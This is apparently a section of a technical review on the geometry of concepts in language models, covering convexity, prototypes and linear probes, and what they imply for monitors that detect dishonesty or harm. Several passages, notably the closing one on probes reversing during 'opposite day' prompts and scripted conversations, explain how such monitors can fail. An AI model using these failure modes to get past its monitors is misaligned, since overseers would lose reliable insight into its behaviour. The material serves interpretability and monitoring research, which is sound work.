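Part of the shift in similarity may come from vote-splitting. Norway would draw votes from people who might otherwise choose Sweden, even if no weights changed. Vote-splitting alone would leave the combined share of the Nordic countries unchanged. That share fell from 49% to 40%, so only 9 of the 35 points that Sweden lost need another explanation. Vote-splitting explains less of the shift in a similar experiment with drawings of faces. People compared a neutral face with a frowning face, a smiling face and a third face. The frowning face received 44% of choices when the third face was smiling, but the two frowning faces together received only 20% when the third was frowning.

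The same calculation contradicts Tversky's theory in an example from Tversky and Gati. England received 37.5% of choices as the country most similar to Israel when the other options were Syria and Iran. When France replaced Syria, England and France together received 54.5%, although the theory predicts that Israel should then seem less like the European countries. Another of their studies avoids the problem because it used ratings instead of choices. On a 20-point scale, people rated neighbouring countries 0.57 points more similar when the list covered Europe and the Americas than when it covered only one of them. The effect of context on similarity is therefore probably real but modest. The effect on sorting is much larger, and sorting is closer to what a probe does.

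A change in weights is a more serious problem for a linear probe than asymmetry, because it changes which direction is useful. In the country-sorting example, the first entry of a vector can stand for being in the Middle East and the second for having a Muslim majority, so England is (0, 0), Israel is (1, 0) and Iran is (1, 1). When the set included Syria, most people sorted by religion and put Israel with England. When France replaced Syria, most sorted by region and put Israel with Iran. The useful direction is therefore (0, 1) with Syria and (1, 0) with France. A probe trained in either context would misplace Israel in the other, even though the model represents both features as directions.

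More generally, suppose a concept is a weighted sum of features, with different weights in each context. The best direction for steering or reading the concept then changes with the weights. If the direction in a new context is at an angle φ to the one a probe learned, the gap the probe measures between the two class averages shrinks in proportion to cos φ. The gap halves at 60 degrees and disappears at 90, and beyond 90 the probe's predictions reverse. Collecting more examples from the original context would not help. A single harm direction could fail in this way if people judging harm weigh injury, consent and intent differently in different situations.

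Human context effects don't show whether this happens in a language model. Each activation reflects the text before it, so the model may apply the weights for a context in its early layers and place the result along one common direction. A probe on a later layer would then work in every context. Or the model may store the separate features the same way throughout and weigh them only when it produces an answer. A probe on the stored features would then need different weights for each context.

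An experiment could tell these possibilities apart by keeping the items fixed and changing only the context. Researchers would train a probe in each of two contexts, test each probe in the other context, and train a third probe on both. If the first two probes fail to transfer but the combined probe works, a common direction exists and the single-context probes missed it. If the combined linear probe also fails, while the separate probes succeed in their own contexts, the useful direction depends on context at that layer. The answer may vary with model size. Marks and Tegmark found opposite truth directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements, but these directions lined up in the bigger LLaMA-2. Context effects in truth probes, which the section on honesty and lying covers, are thus more relevant to monitoring than asymmetries in similarity judgments, such as whether North Korea resembles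 China more than China resembles North Korea.

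## Convex concepts, prototypes and straight boundaries

A linear probe works only if a concept's members lie on one side of a flat boundary. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) argues that the concepts people find natural are convex regions of a psychological space. A flat boundary can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. If concepts also form convex regions in a language model's activations, a linear probe should be able to separate any two such concepts. It may still fail to separate one concept from everything else, which is what most monitors have to do.

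### Gärdenfors's claim

A conceptual space has one dimension for each way objects can differ, such as temperature, weight or pitch, and each object is a point in the space. Integral dimensions, like the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour, make up a domain. Gärdenfors's criterion is that "a natural concept is a convex region of a conceptual space," so if two shades are red, every shade between them should be red too. His narrower version from 2000, which *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) adopts, applies only to properties within one domain, such as red, round or sweet. It doesn't cover concepts like apple or dog, which involve several domains.

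The criterion rules out some artificial concepts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. In a space of colour and time, grue things do not form a convex region, so Gärdenfors counts the concept as unnatural.

The best evidence for convex concepts comes from colour. Languages divide colours differently, but Gärdenfors conjectured that every colour word in every language covers a convex region. In 2010, the linguist Gerhard Jäger examined colour terms from many languages and found only negligible departures from convexity. Vowels also fit the pattern. Two resonant frequencies largely determine which vowel a listener hears, and in a 1961 experiment on American speech, examples of each vowel formed a convex patch when plotted by the logarithms of those frequencies. In 2016, Igor Douven asked people to sort pictures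 of vessels into vases and bowls, and nearly all their answers were consistent with convex regions.

All of this evidence concerns things people see or hear. Hernández-Conde notes in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that Gärdenfors himself accepts the colour evidence does not automatically extend to other domains. Nobody has mapped a space of human judgments about honesty and checked whether lies form a convex region in it.

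According to *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), Gärdenfors's other main argument is that convex regions are easy to learn. Someone who has heard two shades called "red" can infer that the shades between them are red too. A learner can also store just one prototype per concept and assign each new item to the concept with the nearest prototype. With straight-line distances, this rule divides the whole space into convex cells, called a Voronoi tessellation.

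Hernández-Conde objects that this saving in memory comes from the prototypes. A learner who measured distance differently would store just as few points but might form non-convex regions. The argument from learning therefore supports convexity only if psychological distance is Euclidean.

### From prototypes to a linear probe

The nearest-prototype rule leads directly to a linear probe. Let p and q be the prototypes of two concepts and x a new item. The item belongs with p if

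|x − p|² < |x − q|².

Multiplying out both sides gives

|x|² − 2p·x + |p|² < |x|² − 2q·x + |q|².

The term |x|² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

2(p − q)·x > |p|² − |q|².

The left side is a weighted sum of the entries of x and the right side is a fixed number, so the boundary is flat and perpendicular to p − q. For example, if p = (3, 1) and q = (1, 1), then p − q = (2, 0), |p|² = 10 and |q|² = 2. The rule becomes 4x₁ > 8, so the boundary is the line x₁ = 2, halfway between the prototypes.

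This is the difference-of-means probe with the class averages as prototypes. With the earlier averages of (4, 5) for honest answers and (1, 1) for dishonest ones, the formula gives 6x₁ + 8x₂ > 39, which is the earlier probe multiplied by 10. So a developer who uses this probe is in effect assuming that honesty and dishonesty each have a prototype and that each answer belongs to the class with the nearer one. If a model's concepts worked that way, the probe's boundary would be exactly right.

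However, the probe's score measures how much closer an item x is to p than to q in squared distance, |x − q|² − |x − p|², not how typical the item is. In the example above, the prototype (3, 1) scores 4. The point (10, 1) scores 32, although it is 7 units from the prototype and therefore much less typical. For a concept that lies between two others, as orange lies between red and yellow, typicality rises and then falls along the line from red to yellow, so a projection onto that line can't track it.

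A concept can be convex whether its degree of membership peaks at a prototype or keeps increasing in one direction. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* defines a graded concept as a log-concave function that gives each point a degree of membership between 0 and 1, so the points above any given degree form a convex region. Both a bell-shaped curve centred on a prototype and the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, which never comes back down, satisfy this definition. A monitor that measures "how honest" an answer is needs a graded direction, which is a stronger claim than Gärdenfors's claim of convexity.

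If the weights of the dimensions change with context, as in Tversky's experiments, the boundary stays flat but rotates. Suppose the two prototypes differ by 2 on each of two dimensions. If the first dimension then counts four times as much in the squared distance, the direction that best separates them rotates by about 31 degrees, from (1, 1) to (4, 1).

### One concept against everything else

Most monitors look for one concept, such as deception, among everything else a model might be doing, rather than choosing between two concepts. A flat boundary can separate a concept's region from all the rest of the space only if the rest is convex too. Both must then be half-spaces, each extending without limit on its side of the boundary.

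A linear probe can fail on a convex concept. Suppose the concept is a disc of radius 1, and everything else lies in a ring around it, between 2 and 3 units from the centre. The points (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0) are both in the ring, and their midpoint is the centre of the disc, so any straight boundary that keeps both points on one side also keeps the centre on that side. If both classes are spread evenly around the centre, a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5 in every direction, which is no better than guessing.

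The same concept becomes linear if the model also computes the squared distance from the centre. This squared distance is at most 1 for points in the disc and at least 4 for points in the ring, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. Whether a concept is linear can therefore depend on what the model has computed by a given layer. For the same reason, a concept that is convex in a human similarity space need not be convex in a model's activations. It stays convex if the activations are a stretched, rotated or shifted copy of the human space, but a model could also bend that space, and the concept might then no longer be convex.

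The disc shows that a convex concept isn't guaranteed to be linearly separable from everything outside it, but real activations may be easier to separate. A probe needs to separate only the activations that actually occur, which fill a small part of the space, and separation gets easier as the number of dimensions grows.

A more ordinary difficulty arises when a concept has several rivals. Suppose we add a third prototype, r = (3, −1), to p = (3, 1) and q = (1, 1). An item is nearer to p than to q if x₁ > 2, and nearer to p than to r if x₂ > 0, so the region for p is the corner where both conditions hold. A probe trained only on p and q assigns everything with x₁ > 2 to p, including r. A probe with direction (1, 1) and threshold 3 classifies all three prototypes correctly, but it assigns (1, 5) to p when the nearest prototype is q. In the same way, a probe trained to tell honest answers from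 lies learns the boundary between those two, but its training doesn't determine where fiction or an honest mistake would fall.

If the concept is convex, a developer can fix this with more probes. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, point out that every convex region is the overlap of half-spaces, though it may take infinitely many. A practical monitor could use a few probes and accept an activation only if it passes all of them. Four probes, pointing right, left, up and down, each with a threshold of 1.4, are enough to separate the disc from the ring. Every point of the disc passes all four, and every point of the ring fails at least one.

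Combining convex concepts with "and" preserves convexity, but combining them with "or" may not. If sycophancy means either flattering the user or abandoning a correct answer under pressure, each habit could be convex while sycophancy as a whole is not. For example, Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. A flat boundary can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours on the circle, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

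### Objections to convexity

Gärdenfors argues that a convex region has a centre, which can serve as its prototype, and that a set of prototypes divides a space into convex regions. Hernández-Conde replies that prototypes guarantee only that a region is star-shaped, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line from its prototype to any of its members. A five-pointed star with its prototype at the centre meets this condition but is not convex, because a line between the tips of two arms passes outside it.

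The proof that each region is star-shaped around its prototype p needs only the triangle inequality. Suppose an item x belongs with p. Then a circle around x that just reaches p has no other prototype inside it. For any point between x and p, the circle around that point that just reaches p lies inside the first circle. It therefore contains no other prototype either, so that point also belongs with p. The argument holds for both city-block and Euclidean distance. The difference between star-shaped and convex regions matters considerably for a probe, because two star-shaped regions can be separate and still have no flat boundary between them. An L-shape is star-shaped around its corner, but no straight line can separate it from a small disc placed in the angle between its arms.

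City-block distance produces such bent regions. Suppose two prototypes are at (0, 0) and (8, 4). The point (1, 8) is 9 units from the first prototype and 11 from the second, and (5, 0) is 5 units from the first and 7 from the second, so both points belong with the first. But the point halfway between (1, 8) and (5, 0), which is (3, 4), is 7 units from the first prototype and only 5 from the second, so it belongs with the second.

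Integral dimensions usually fit the Euclidean rule, which would keep regions convex within a domain like colour, but Hernández-Conde points out that the fit is only approximate. The city-block and Euclidean rules belong to a family that raises each difference to a power k, adds the results and takes the k-th root, with k = 1 for city-block distance and k = 2 for Euclidean. In a 1972 experiment with integral dimensions, k = 1.7 fit best, which makes the regions slightly non-convex. This refutes a strict convexity requirement, but a linear probe would misclassify only some of the cases close to a slightly bent boundary.

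Unequal experience with concepts could have a larger effect. In Hernández-Conde's example, someone has seen hundreds of dogs and very few foxes, and so hesitates to call a strange animal a fox. He suggests multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples seen. Suppose the dog prototype is at (0, 0) with a multiplier of about 1, and the fox prototype is at (3, 0) with a multiplier of 2 because the person has seen only one fox. The animals that count as foxes then fill a disc of radius 2 centred on (4, 0), surrounded by dogs, so no flat boundary separates the two concepts. For example, an animal at (7, 0) is closer to the fox prototype but counts as a dog, because 2 × 4 is more than 7.

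Hernández-Conde acknowledges that it is an open question whether people behave this way. The result also depends on how experience enters the calculation. If familiarity adds a constant to the comparison of squared distances instead of multiplying them, the boundary stays flat and only the threshold moves. Adjusting the threshold in logistic regression to account for a rare class has the same effect.

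Gärdenfors has also used an argument from communication to support convexity. In 2007, Jäger analysed a game in which a speaker sees a point in a similarity space and chooses one of a few words, and a hearer guesses the point from the word. Both do better when the guess is closer. Over many rounds, the players come to use the words in a way that divides the space into Voronoi cells. The argument is attractive here because it concerns words, which language models learn from, and doesn't require anyone to have prototypes in their head. But Jäger assumed Euclidean distance, and Hernández-Conde objects that this assumption already guarantees convexity.

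Some everyday concepts look non-convex. Apples can be red or green, but the colours between red and green include orange, and apples aren't orange. Similarly, swans can be black or white but not grey. Gärdenfors replied in 2019 that he meant convexity as an empirical claim, not a logical truth, and that the concept of a swan is represented by shape rather than colour. This reply is reasonable for swans, but without a rule for deciding which domains count, a defender of convexity could drop any domain in which a concept isn't convex.

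The difficulty is worst for concepts that span several domains, which include most nouns. These are among the most natural concepts people have, and children learn many of them before colour words. They are useful because they capture correlations; for example, an animal shaped like a dog will probably bark. Correlations can conflict with convexity when the domains are separable, because distance across them is then city-block distance. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* notes that the only convex regions under this distance are boxes lined up with the axes. A box for the concept of a child that covers ages 2 to 12 and heights of 80 to 155 centimetres includes a two-year-old who is 155 centimetres tall. A region that leaves out such cases to capture the correlation between age and height is not a box, so it is not convex under this distance.

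A flat boundary can separate two concepts well even if their full regions are not convex, as long as the gap between them is wide enough. Natural concepts such as "dog" and "bird" tend to pick out clusters, with boundaries in parts of the space where few things exist. Hardly any animals are halfway between a dog and a bird. This argument is weaker for honesty, because half-truths, flattery and selective omissions may fill the space between a frank answer and a lie.

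### Are human categories linearly separable?

In 2004, psychologists in Leuven and London tested linear separability on everyday categories with a method much like training a linear probe. They chose 13 pairs of related categories, eight of natural kinds, such as birds and mammals or trees and flowers, and five of artifacts, such as clothing and accessories. Flemish speakers listed members of each category and typical features. Other people then recorded in a grid which items had which features. The researchers used these grids to build similarity spaces of two to five dimensions, then fitted a logistic regression to find the best flat boundary between the categories in each pair.

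Seven of the eight natural-kind pairs were perfectly separable in as few as two dimensions. The eighth, fruits and vegetables, needed five. None of the artifact pairs was perfectly separable in any number of dimensions, but in five dimensions the boundaries still classified at least 95% of items correctly for every pair except kitchen utensils and tableware. In two dimensions, the boundary for that pair classified 73% of items correctly, compared with 57% for labelling everything a kitchen utensil. Corkscrews, knives and oven gloves were always on the wrong side.

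Some objects could belong to both categories in a pair, such as a bucket, which is useful for cleaning and gardening. But removing the items that people had listed under both categories did not make the artifact pairs perfectly separable. In a second experiment, 11 people had to choose one category for each item. Under the majority's choices, vehicles and construction machines became perfectly separable in four and five dimensions, but the other four artifact pairs did not. High success rates were not automatic, since the best boundaries did far worse, usually by 25 percentage points or more, when the researchers assigned items to categories at random.

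The boundary may have worked well for living things partly because people sort them by resemblance. In the first experiment, people listed whales as fish and bats as birds, so the boundary could agree with them by following appearance. When they had to choose, some people called the sperm whale a mammal, though its features placed it among the fish. Rhubarb has the features of a vegetable, but people use it in jams and desserts and called it a fruit. A category that depends on use or background knowledge can therefore group things differently than similarity would. Honesty is arguably such a category, since a true statement and a lie can differ only in what the speaker believes.

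Two features of the test made linear separation easier to find. The similarity spaces were built from features that people had listed for those very categories, so the spaces were likely to contain whatever distinguishes the categories. The test also compared categories two at a time, so it does not show that a flat boundary could separate birds from everything else. In an earlier study, published in 1999, Barbara Malt and colleagues used photographs of containers instead of words. The objects that people called by one name, such as "bottle" or "jar", were not linearly separable in a two-dimensional similarity space.

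Other experiments test whether people learn linearly separable categories more easily. Suppose one category contains small light squares and large dark ones, and another contains small dark squares and large light ones. No weighted sum of size and shade can separate the two. If people learned by averaging examples into a prototype, such categories should be very hard to learn. Medin and Schwanenflugel found in 1981 that people did not learn separable categories any faster, in line with experiments before and after theirs. But J. David Smith and colleagues found evidence for prototype-like learning in 1997, as did Blair and Homa in 2001. These later experiments used categories that were more distinct and had many examples, and some used four categories instead of two.

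The number of examples may explain part of the disagreement. With only a few items, people can memorise each one and compare new items with those they remember. This is called exemplar learning, and it allows a category to have any shape. But exemplar learning also extends beyond small artificial categories. Later studies found that when people decided whether an unfamiliar plant food was a fruit or a vegetable, they relied more on the most similar food they knew than on a prototype. So human learning does not require flat boundaries, even if many of the categories in human language have them.

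### Convexity in neural networks

Tětková and colleagues measured convexity in networks trained on images, speech, text, wrist-movement data and pictures of blood cells. To compute their Euclidean score, they take two activations that the network assigns to the same class, pass ten evenly spaced points on the line between them through the remaining layers, and count how many are assigned to that class. This is a stronger test than decoding because it checks how the rest of the network classifies activations that no input produced.

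Their other measure, the graph score, allows for curved arrangements. It connects each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, finds the shortest path between two members of a class, and measures the proportion of points along that path that also belong to the class. A horseshoe-shaped cluster can score well even though a straight line between its two ends leaves the cluster. High graph convexity is therefore weaker evidence that a linear probe will work than high Euclidean convexity is. Across classes, the two scores had a correlation of 0.57.

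Both scores were well above chance for all five kinds of data. With randomly assigned labels, the graph score would be about one divided by the number of classes. In the movement network, the Euclidean score rose from about 80% in the first layer to 100% in the last. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the specific classes, generally made those classes more convex.

The 100% score in the last layer is mathematically guaranteed. The network's final step computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries for each class and chooses the class with the highest sum. If a class has the highest sum at two points, it also has the highest sum at every point between them, because every class's sum changes at a constant rate along the line. For the networks that had not been fine-tuned, Tětková and colleagues defined the classes by training such a final step themselves. Therefore, only the scores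 from earlier layers are evidence about what the networks learned.

The same proof applies to the last step of a language model, so the activations for which "queen" is the most likely next word form a convex region. But a lie can begin with almost any word, so the activations that lead to lies may be spread across many such regions, and a union of convex regions need not be convex.

Tětková and colleagues also tested Gärdenfors's argument that convexity helps learning. They compared each class's convexity before fine-tuning with the share of its members that the network recognised afterwards. The correlation was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score. Both correlations are statistically reliable but account for only 5 to 6% of the variation between classes. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, a news article from the team's university about the later journal version, Jensen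 (2025) states more strongly that the more convex the regions, the better the model will learn the task.

There is also some evidence linking convexity to human judgment. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that both before and after fine-tuning, the graph score in image networks correlated with how well the networks matched people's choices of the odd one out among images.

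The text results come from RoBERTa, an older model trained to fill in missing words. The classes were the topics of posts from 20 internet newsgroups. RoBERTa's graph score stayed roughly level across layers, while its Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half of the network. A linear layer on top of the original model identified the topic of 60% of posts, compared with about 69% after fine-tuning, so a convex region does not guarantee that the model puts the right posts in it. Topics are an easier case than honesty, because posts about hockey and posts about cryptography use different words, while an honest answer and a lie may use nearly the same ones.

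## Why training pushes concepts towards directions, and where it does not

Besides the geometry of human concepts, the way a language model computes and learns is a reason to expect linear geometry in the model. This reason would apply even if human concepts had no geometry, and it helps explain why models store some concepts as directions. But experiments have also found concepts that models store as circles or curves, and directions that reverse during a conversation.

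### One vector for a constant shift

In Park and colleagues' derivation, each word has a vector γ. Adding a vector s to the context vector changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by s · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), regardless of the original context vector.

A concept that has the same effect in every context therefore takes few resources to store, because one vector is enough. Suppose evidence that a text is about a woman should multiply the odds of "queen" over "king" by 20, and the odds of "she" over "he" by 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so if the two token vectors in each pair differ by (1, 0), the model can add (3, 0) to the context vector in every case. If the same evidence should raise the odds in some contexts and lower them in others, no single vector would work, and earlier layers would have to compute a different one for each context. According to Lee and colleagues,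 the idea that networks favour directions because they take few resources to use remains largely speculative.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of this argument for a simplified model of language. In the model, yes-or-no concepts determine the next token, and each combination of answers has its own token. "King" might be royal and male, and "queen" royal and female. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The probability of the next token depends only on the concepts the context settles.

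The theorem assumes that when a context leaves gender open, the model gives every pair of tokens that differ only in gender the same log-odds, equal to the overall log-odds of male to female. Let v be the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen", and w the difference between those for "man" and "woman". If f is the vector of a context that leaves gender open, the log-odds for the two pairs are f · v and f · w. These are equal, so v − w is perpendicular to every such f. This means v and w have the same projection onto the space spanned by these context vectors, so gender has a single direction there.

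This assumption holds if all the concepts are independent, but not if, for example, knowing that someone is royal changes the odds that the person is male. For concepts that depend on one another, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the difference vectors lie in a low-dimensional space, which may have more than one dimension. Honesty probably correlates with many other properties of a text, so this weaker result is more relevant to a monitor.

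The theorem also leaves out contexts that determine the concept's value. If a context makes clear that the ruler is female, "king" should have a probability of zero, so the log-odds have no finite target. Jiang and colleagues show that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step to reduce its errors, lines up the vectors in this case too. For example, suppose the context vectors are fixed at (1, 0) for "female" and (−1, 0) for "male". Training then increases the first entry of every female-minus-male difference and leaves the second entry unchanged. Two differences that start at (0, 1) and (0, −2) point in opposite directions, but once they reach (10, 1) and (10, −2) they are only about 17 degrees apart. They align perfectly only in the limit, because the updates shrink as the first entry grows.

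If training also changes the context vectors, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the context vectors lines up with the token differences too, so the same direction can be used to read the concept and to steer it. This proof covers one concept, two contexts and a simplified measure of error. Simulations with three to seven concepts gave similar results, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 between vectors for the same concept. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence lined up better with related word pairs than with unrelated ones, but the match was weaker than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

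Like Park and colleagues' proofs, these cover only the output layer. For the middle layers, Lee and colleagues point to a possible clue in experiments by Jack Merullo and colleagues. A linear formula could convert a middle-layer activation for a country into the final-layer representation of its capital, but this failed for companies and their chief executives, even though earlier work had found that models learned both relations well. The linear relations were those whose terms often appeared together in the training data. It is still unknown whether appearing together often causes the linearity.

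### How a truth direction can form

Truth is harder to explain than gender because no pair of words differs only in truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first falsehood can better predict the second.

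The evidence comes from labels for about 71,000 events mentioned in 2,913 news articles. Annotators marked 2.1% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an event happened, and an accurate article can report that something did not happen, so the clustering is only indirect evidence that false claims appear together.

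Ravfogel and colleagues then built a toy language in which each text consists of two subject-attribute pairs, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Both attributes are correct in a fixed share of texts and random in the rest. Distinguishing the two types of text helps a model predict the last word. With very many possible attributes, it lowers the prediction loss by one bit per text if half the texts have correct attributes, and by about 0.08 bits if 99% do.

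A one-layer model can detect a false text by comparing the attribute with the one it has memorised. After "France, Paris", the subject contributes its memorised attribute minus itself (Paris − France), and the attribute contributes its memorised subject minus itself (France − Paris). These sum to zero. After "France, Rome", the sum is (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), which has length 2 if the four vectors are mutually perpendicular and each has length 1.

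At this stage, truth is not linearly decodable. A false statement makes the activation longer, but the extra length points in a different direction for each pair of facts. True statements are in the middle, surrounded by false ones, like the disc and ring in the previous section. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no flat boundary separates true statements from false ones.

Normalisation, a standard step that rescales each activation to a fixed length, can make truth linear in the example above. Suppose every activation also has a component of 1 in some constant direction, such as the one that marks a word's position in the text. A true statement adds nothing to the activation, so this component is still 1 after rescaling to length 1. A false statement adds a perpendicular vector of length 2, which makes the total length √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, so rescaling shrinks the component to 0.45.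 A probe with a threshold of 0.7 on this component therefore separates true statements from false ones. Rescaling also makes the model more confident in its memorised answer after a true statement than after a false one.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on texts that were 99% true, it memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but a truth direction appeared only after about 7,500, and did so abruptly. The direction still appeared when 99.9% of the texts were true, but not when all of them were. Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences followed the same sequence. Those experiments used one relation at a time, such as where a person works, so they did not test whether a single direction covers different kinds of fact.

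Llama-3-8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, behaved in some of the ways the theory predicts. The correct answer to a question was about 4.6 times less likely when two false sentences came before the question than when true ones did. Adding the difference between the average "true" and "false" activations at one layer tended to make the correct answer more likely again. Ravfogel and colleagues do not claim that the large model uses the toy model's mechanism. In their account, "true" means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data, so a myth repeated often enough would count as true.

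### Extracting directions for many concepts

The theory covers a few idealised concepts, but researchers have found directions for many more. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, trained a nonlinear predictor on each layer's activations to recognise a concept, using as few as 64 labelled prompts. They then found the directions in which small changes to an activation most affected the predictor's output. Adding the top direction at every layer steered models towards concepts including particular human languages, programming languages, science subjects, Shakespearean English and hallucinated answers. Adding a combination of two concepts' directions steered models towards both at once, for example to produce dishonest answers in verse.

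Because the nonlinear method can find several directions per concept, comparing it with ordinary linear probes gives some idea of how much a single direction misses. The methods performed similarly on one test of whether answers from Llama-3.1-8B contained hallucinations. Using the best single layer, logistic regression was 92.8% accurate and the nonlinear method 91.6%. The nonlinear method did better when Beaglehole and colleagues reused what they had learned from question-answering data to detect hallucinations more generally. There, logistic regression was 71.0% accurate, linear regression 78.6%, and the nonlinear method 82.0%.

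Combining linear regressions from all the layers raised accuracy on the general test to 84.0%, close to the 84.6% reached by the best combination, which included the nonlinear method. So linear probes could still recover most of what the single-layer linear probe missed, but that information was spread across layers. Successful steering is also evidence that many concepts have a useful direction, though that direction needn't contain everything the model represents about the concept.

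### Circles

The argument from log-odds suits yes-or-no concepts, but the day of the week has seven values. Engels and colleagues tested whether models use their circles of days and months by asking questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Engels and colleagues then moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day or month and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

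Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) disputes that interpretation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the time of day moved an activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

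The main direction for time of day was almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle formed by the days of the week. So the same activation contains a graded quantity, time of day, that roughly follows a direction, and seven categories, the days, that do not. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the days are seven separate states arranged in a circle.

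Prompts that were uncertain about the day did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. When a prompt said that a flight left "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days, and moved inwards as the odds became more even. A linear probe for Monday might therefore give a lower score when Monday is less certain, which would be useful for monitoring. But a low score could also mean that the text is about another day.

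In text from the web, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mainly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius. Such a shift leaves the directions between days almost unchanged, but it can move an activation across a probe's fixed threshold. If honesty behaves similarly, a developer might need to adjust a monitor's threshold for the context even when its direction is right.

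### Why a curve can pass a linear probe

Models do not represent all ordered quantities along a straight line. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-2 represents the years of the twentieth century along a curve that bends through several dimensions, in almost perfect order (a rank correlation above 0.99). Recent years are further apart along the curve. The spacing closely matches a scale based on the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, on which the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

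Modell and colleagues suggest that storing a quantity along a curve in extra dimensions lets later layers compute more from it with linear operations. Suppose a model stores a quantity z, which runs from 0 to 1, as the point (z, z²). A linear probe can read z from the first coordinate. Another probe, with weights (1, −1), computes z − z², which is above 0.16 only when z is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the model stored z along a straight line, no single threshold could pick out the middle of the range. The curve therefore makes more concepts linearly decodable, and a successful linear probe is no evidence that the model stores the underlying quantity along a straight line.

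Curvature causes more trouble for steering. In the same example, the model stores z = 0 at (0, 0), z = 0.5 at (0.5, 0.25) and z = 1 at (1, 1). Steering halfway along the straight line from z = 0 to z = 1 leads to (0.5, 0.5), which misses the point for z = 0.5. This midpoint matches an even mixture of zeros and ones, for which z and z² both average 0.5, so the model might act as if the quantity were either 0 or 1, rather than in between.

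Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar result in a small Llama-3.2 model. They gave it long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution, so it had in effect inferred the mean and spread. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curve.

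Linear probes distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But in the first layer, a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked only on nearby pairs, and its accuracy fell as the means moved further away. Sarfati and colleagues also steered the model by moving activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards those for 700. When the model's predictions averaged 500, they were far too spread out. Moving the activations along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value.

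In this experiment, the model's belief was linearly decodable, but no single direction could change it cleanly. This might not affect a monitor that only has to tell two distant states apart. But developers would have to know whether the concept follows a curve if they wanted a monitor to measure small changes over a wide range, or if they wanted to make a model slightly more honest.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

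In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found directions whose meaning depends on what came earlier in a conversation. They asked Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model yes-or-no questions about basic facts. They recorded the activations for both possible answers to each question, then trained a logistic regression to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The regression worked well on new questions when no other text came before them.

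They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The probe now scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones, and a probe for ethical answers reversed too. This may be because the probes had learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the correct one. The log-odds argument also predicts no constant vector here, because the same fact should raise the odds of "yes" in one context and lower them in another.

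To find a more reliable direction, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data. They then replayed two scripted conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and one in which it makes mystical claims about chakras. The new probe still worked for general science questions, but its scores reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. The model answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly without the conversation and none correctly after it. A monitor using this probe would have scored the false answers as factual.

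When Gemma took each side in turn in a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings switched back and forth. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even when they covered similar topics. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. Ravfogel and colleagues' theory offers a related explanation, though neither team tested it. If a truth direction helps a model predict what a speaker will say next, it may track what is true according to that speaker.

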